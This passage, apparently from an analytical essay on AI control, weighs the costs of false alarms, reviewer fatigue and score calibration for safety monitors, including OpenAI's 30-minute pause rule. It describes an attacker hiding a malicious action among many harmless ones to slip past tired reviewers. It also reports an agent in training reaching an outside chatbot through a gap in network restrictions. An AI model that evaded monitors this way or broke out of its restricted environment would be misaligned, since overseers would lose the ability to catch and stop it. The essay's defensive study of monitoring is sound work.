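| False-alarm budget | Alarms a month | Share reviewers catch | Unsafe calls stopped | Total cost | Total cost if reviewers never tire |
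|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,500 | 100% | 532 | $242,000 | $242,000 |
| 0.5% | 5,700 | 99% | 713 | $172,000 | $167,000 |
| 1% | 10,800 | 88% | 708 | $200,000 | $154,000 |
| 2% | 20,800 | 68% | 593 | $308,000 | $170,000 |
| 5% | 50,900 | 20% | 187 | $661,000 | $286,000 |

Doubling the budget from 0.5% to 1% nearly doubles the number of alarms and stops slightly fewer unsafe calls. The best threshold moves because each extra alarm costs $5 and also makes the other reviews worse. At about 5,700 alarms a month, one more alarm lowers the reviewers' reliability by 0.002 percentage points. They handle 724 unsafe calls, so the expected loss from that is about $7.24. The threshold becomes

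(5 + 7.24) / (500 × 0.986) ≈ 2.5%,

instead of 1%. An operator with perfectly calibrated probabilities and a 1% threshold would be sending reviewers too many calls. Calibration still helps with the correction, since the formula needs a probability to compare with 2.5%, but a false-alarm budget of 0.5% would lead to almost the same alarms.

Attackers can also exploit tired reviewers. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the monitor escalated 88% of routine actions, hiding the malicious action among 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time. When the monitor escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. Raising the threshold to escalate fewer actions works as a defence only if the malicious action still scores above it.

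All of this follows from an assumed fatigue curve, which Turan presents as a model while calling for a study of real reviewers. The curve assumes that a fresh reviewer misses nothing, which is optimistic given how few of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's study is evidence that people miss dangers among routine prompts, but it doesn't measure how the miss rate changes with the number of prompts. The shape of the curve, which determines the best threshold, is still unknown.

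### What an alarm costs under OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Some alarms cost far more than $5. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March 2026, OpenAI's monitor reviewed the coding agents' sessions only after they had ended. By August, an alarm could interrupt work in progress. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the monitor identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false positive. OpenAI also has a separate target of issuing alerts within 30 minutes after the monitor surfaces the activity. The same document estimates that the monitor uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models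 it watches.

Under this rule, a false alarm takes up the teams' time and may also stop a training run. In an invented example, three people at $100 an hour spend half an hour on each false alarm, which costs $150. If they fail to clear one false alarm in ten, and each unnecessary pause wastes $20,000 of computing, the average false alarm costs $2,150. Most of that cost comes from the pauses, so it depends on how quickly people can rule out an alarm. At the 3.4% precision of Snowflake's flagged sessions, there would be about 28 false alarms for every real one.

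Under the rule, the activity should stop if nobody can resolve a top-priority alert, whether the monitor put the risk of a violation at 2% or 60%. Calibration can therefore affect which cases become top-priority alerts, but not what happens after that. OpenAI doesn't say how its monitor separates these cases from the rest.

On 20 September 2026, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitor detected this about 15 minutes later and a person began a review three minutes after that, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. A better probability would not have shortened that delay, because it came after the alarm. Severity ratings did matter in related cases, some of which the monitor had rated lower than OpenAI expected. In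 some alerts, the agent's failure to find the information it wanted was mistaken for a sign that it had not got out. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports.

OpenAI has since given the monitor more direct control. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system that lets the monitor itself trigger a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds. Automatic stops can also affect customers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of its developer documentation, warns that the monitor can halt a conversation over legitimate activity and that a flag means only that the agent's actions need review. When no person checks an alarm before it takes effect, the threshold alone determines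 how much harmless work is stopped, so an error in the threshold has worse consequences.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares the costs, in real use, of decisions based on the same monitor's raw and calibrated scores. The CASEL simulation comes closest, but its comparison relied on assumed costs and success rates.

A raw threshold and its calibrated equivalent stop the same calls, so a proper test would have to compare ways of choosing the threshold. One version would apply the cost-based threshold to the raw score, another would apply it to the calibrated score, and a third would choose a raw-score threshold that meets a false-alarm budget. All three would use the same predictor and have the same labeling budget. The researchers would then add up the cost of reviews, missed unsafe calls and interrupted work on new tasks with a realistic base rate of unsafe calls.

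The first two versions would be cheap to compare because reviewers would only need to check calls that the two treat differently. With the overconfident predictor that doubles the log-odds, a 1% threshold on the raw score lets through every call with a true risk below 9.1%, while the calibrated version sends every call above 1% to review. If scores are normally distributed, about 9,400 of the month's million calls fall between those two risks, and about 250 of them are unsafe. Reviewing a random 1,000 of the 9,400 would cost $5,000 and find about 27 unsafe calls. That sample would put the benefit of calibration at $8.40 per call in this range, give or take about $5, or roughly $79,000 a month. The third version, with a 1% false-alarm budget, would do just as well in this example because its threshold falls at a risk of 1.04%. It therefore needs testing on several services, where the operator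 has to pick a budget without knowing the best one.

The effect on reviewers needs a separate experiment, because calibration could change how they respond even if it doesn't change which calls they see. A reviewer might look closely at a call labelled "87 out of 100" but approve the same call labelled "3% risk". Researchers could show all reviewers the same alarms but randomly assign each to see the raw score, the calibrated probability or no number. If one group refused 13.6% of the dangerous calls, as in Anthropic's study, detecting a rise to 20% in another would take about 530 people in each group, with one dangerous call per person. Varying the number of routine alarms before the dangerous one would also let researchers measure the fatigue curve that Turan had to assume.
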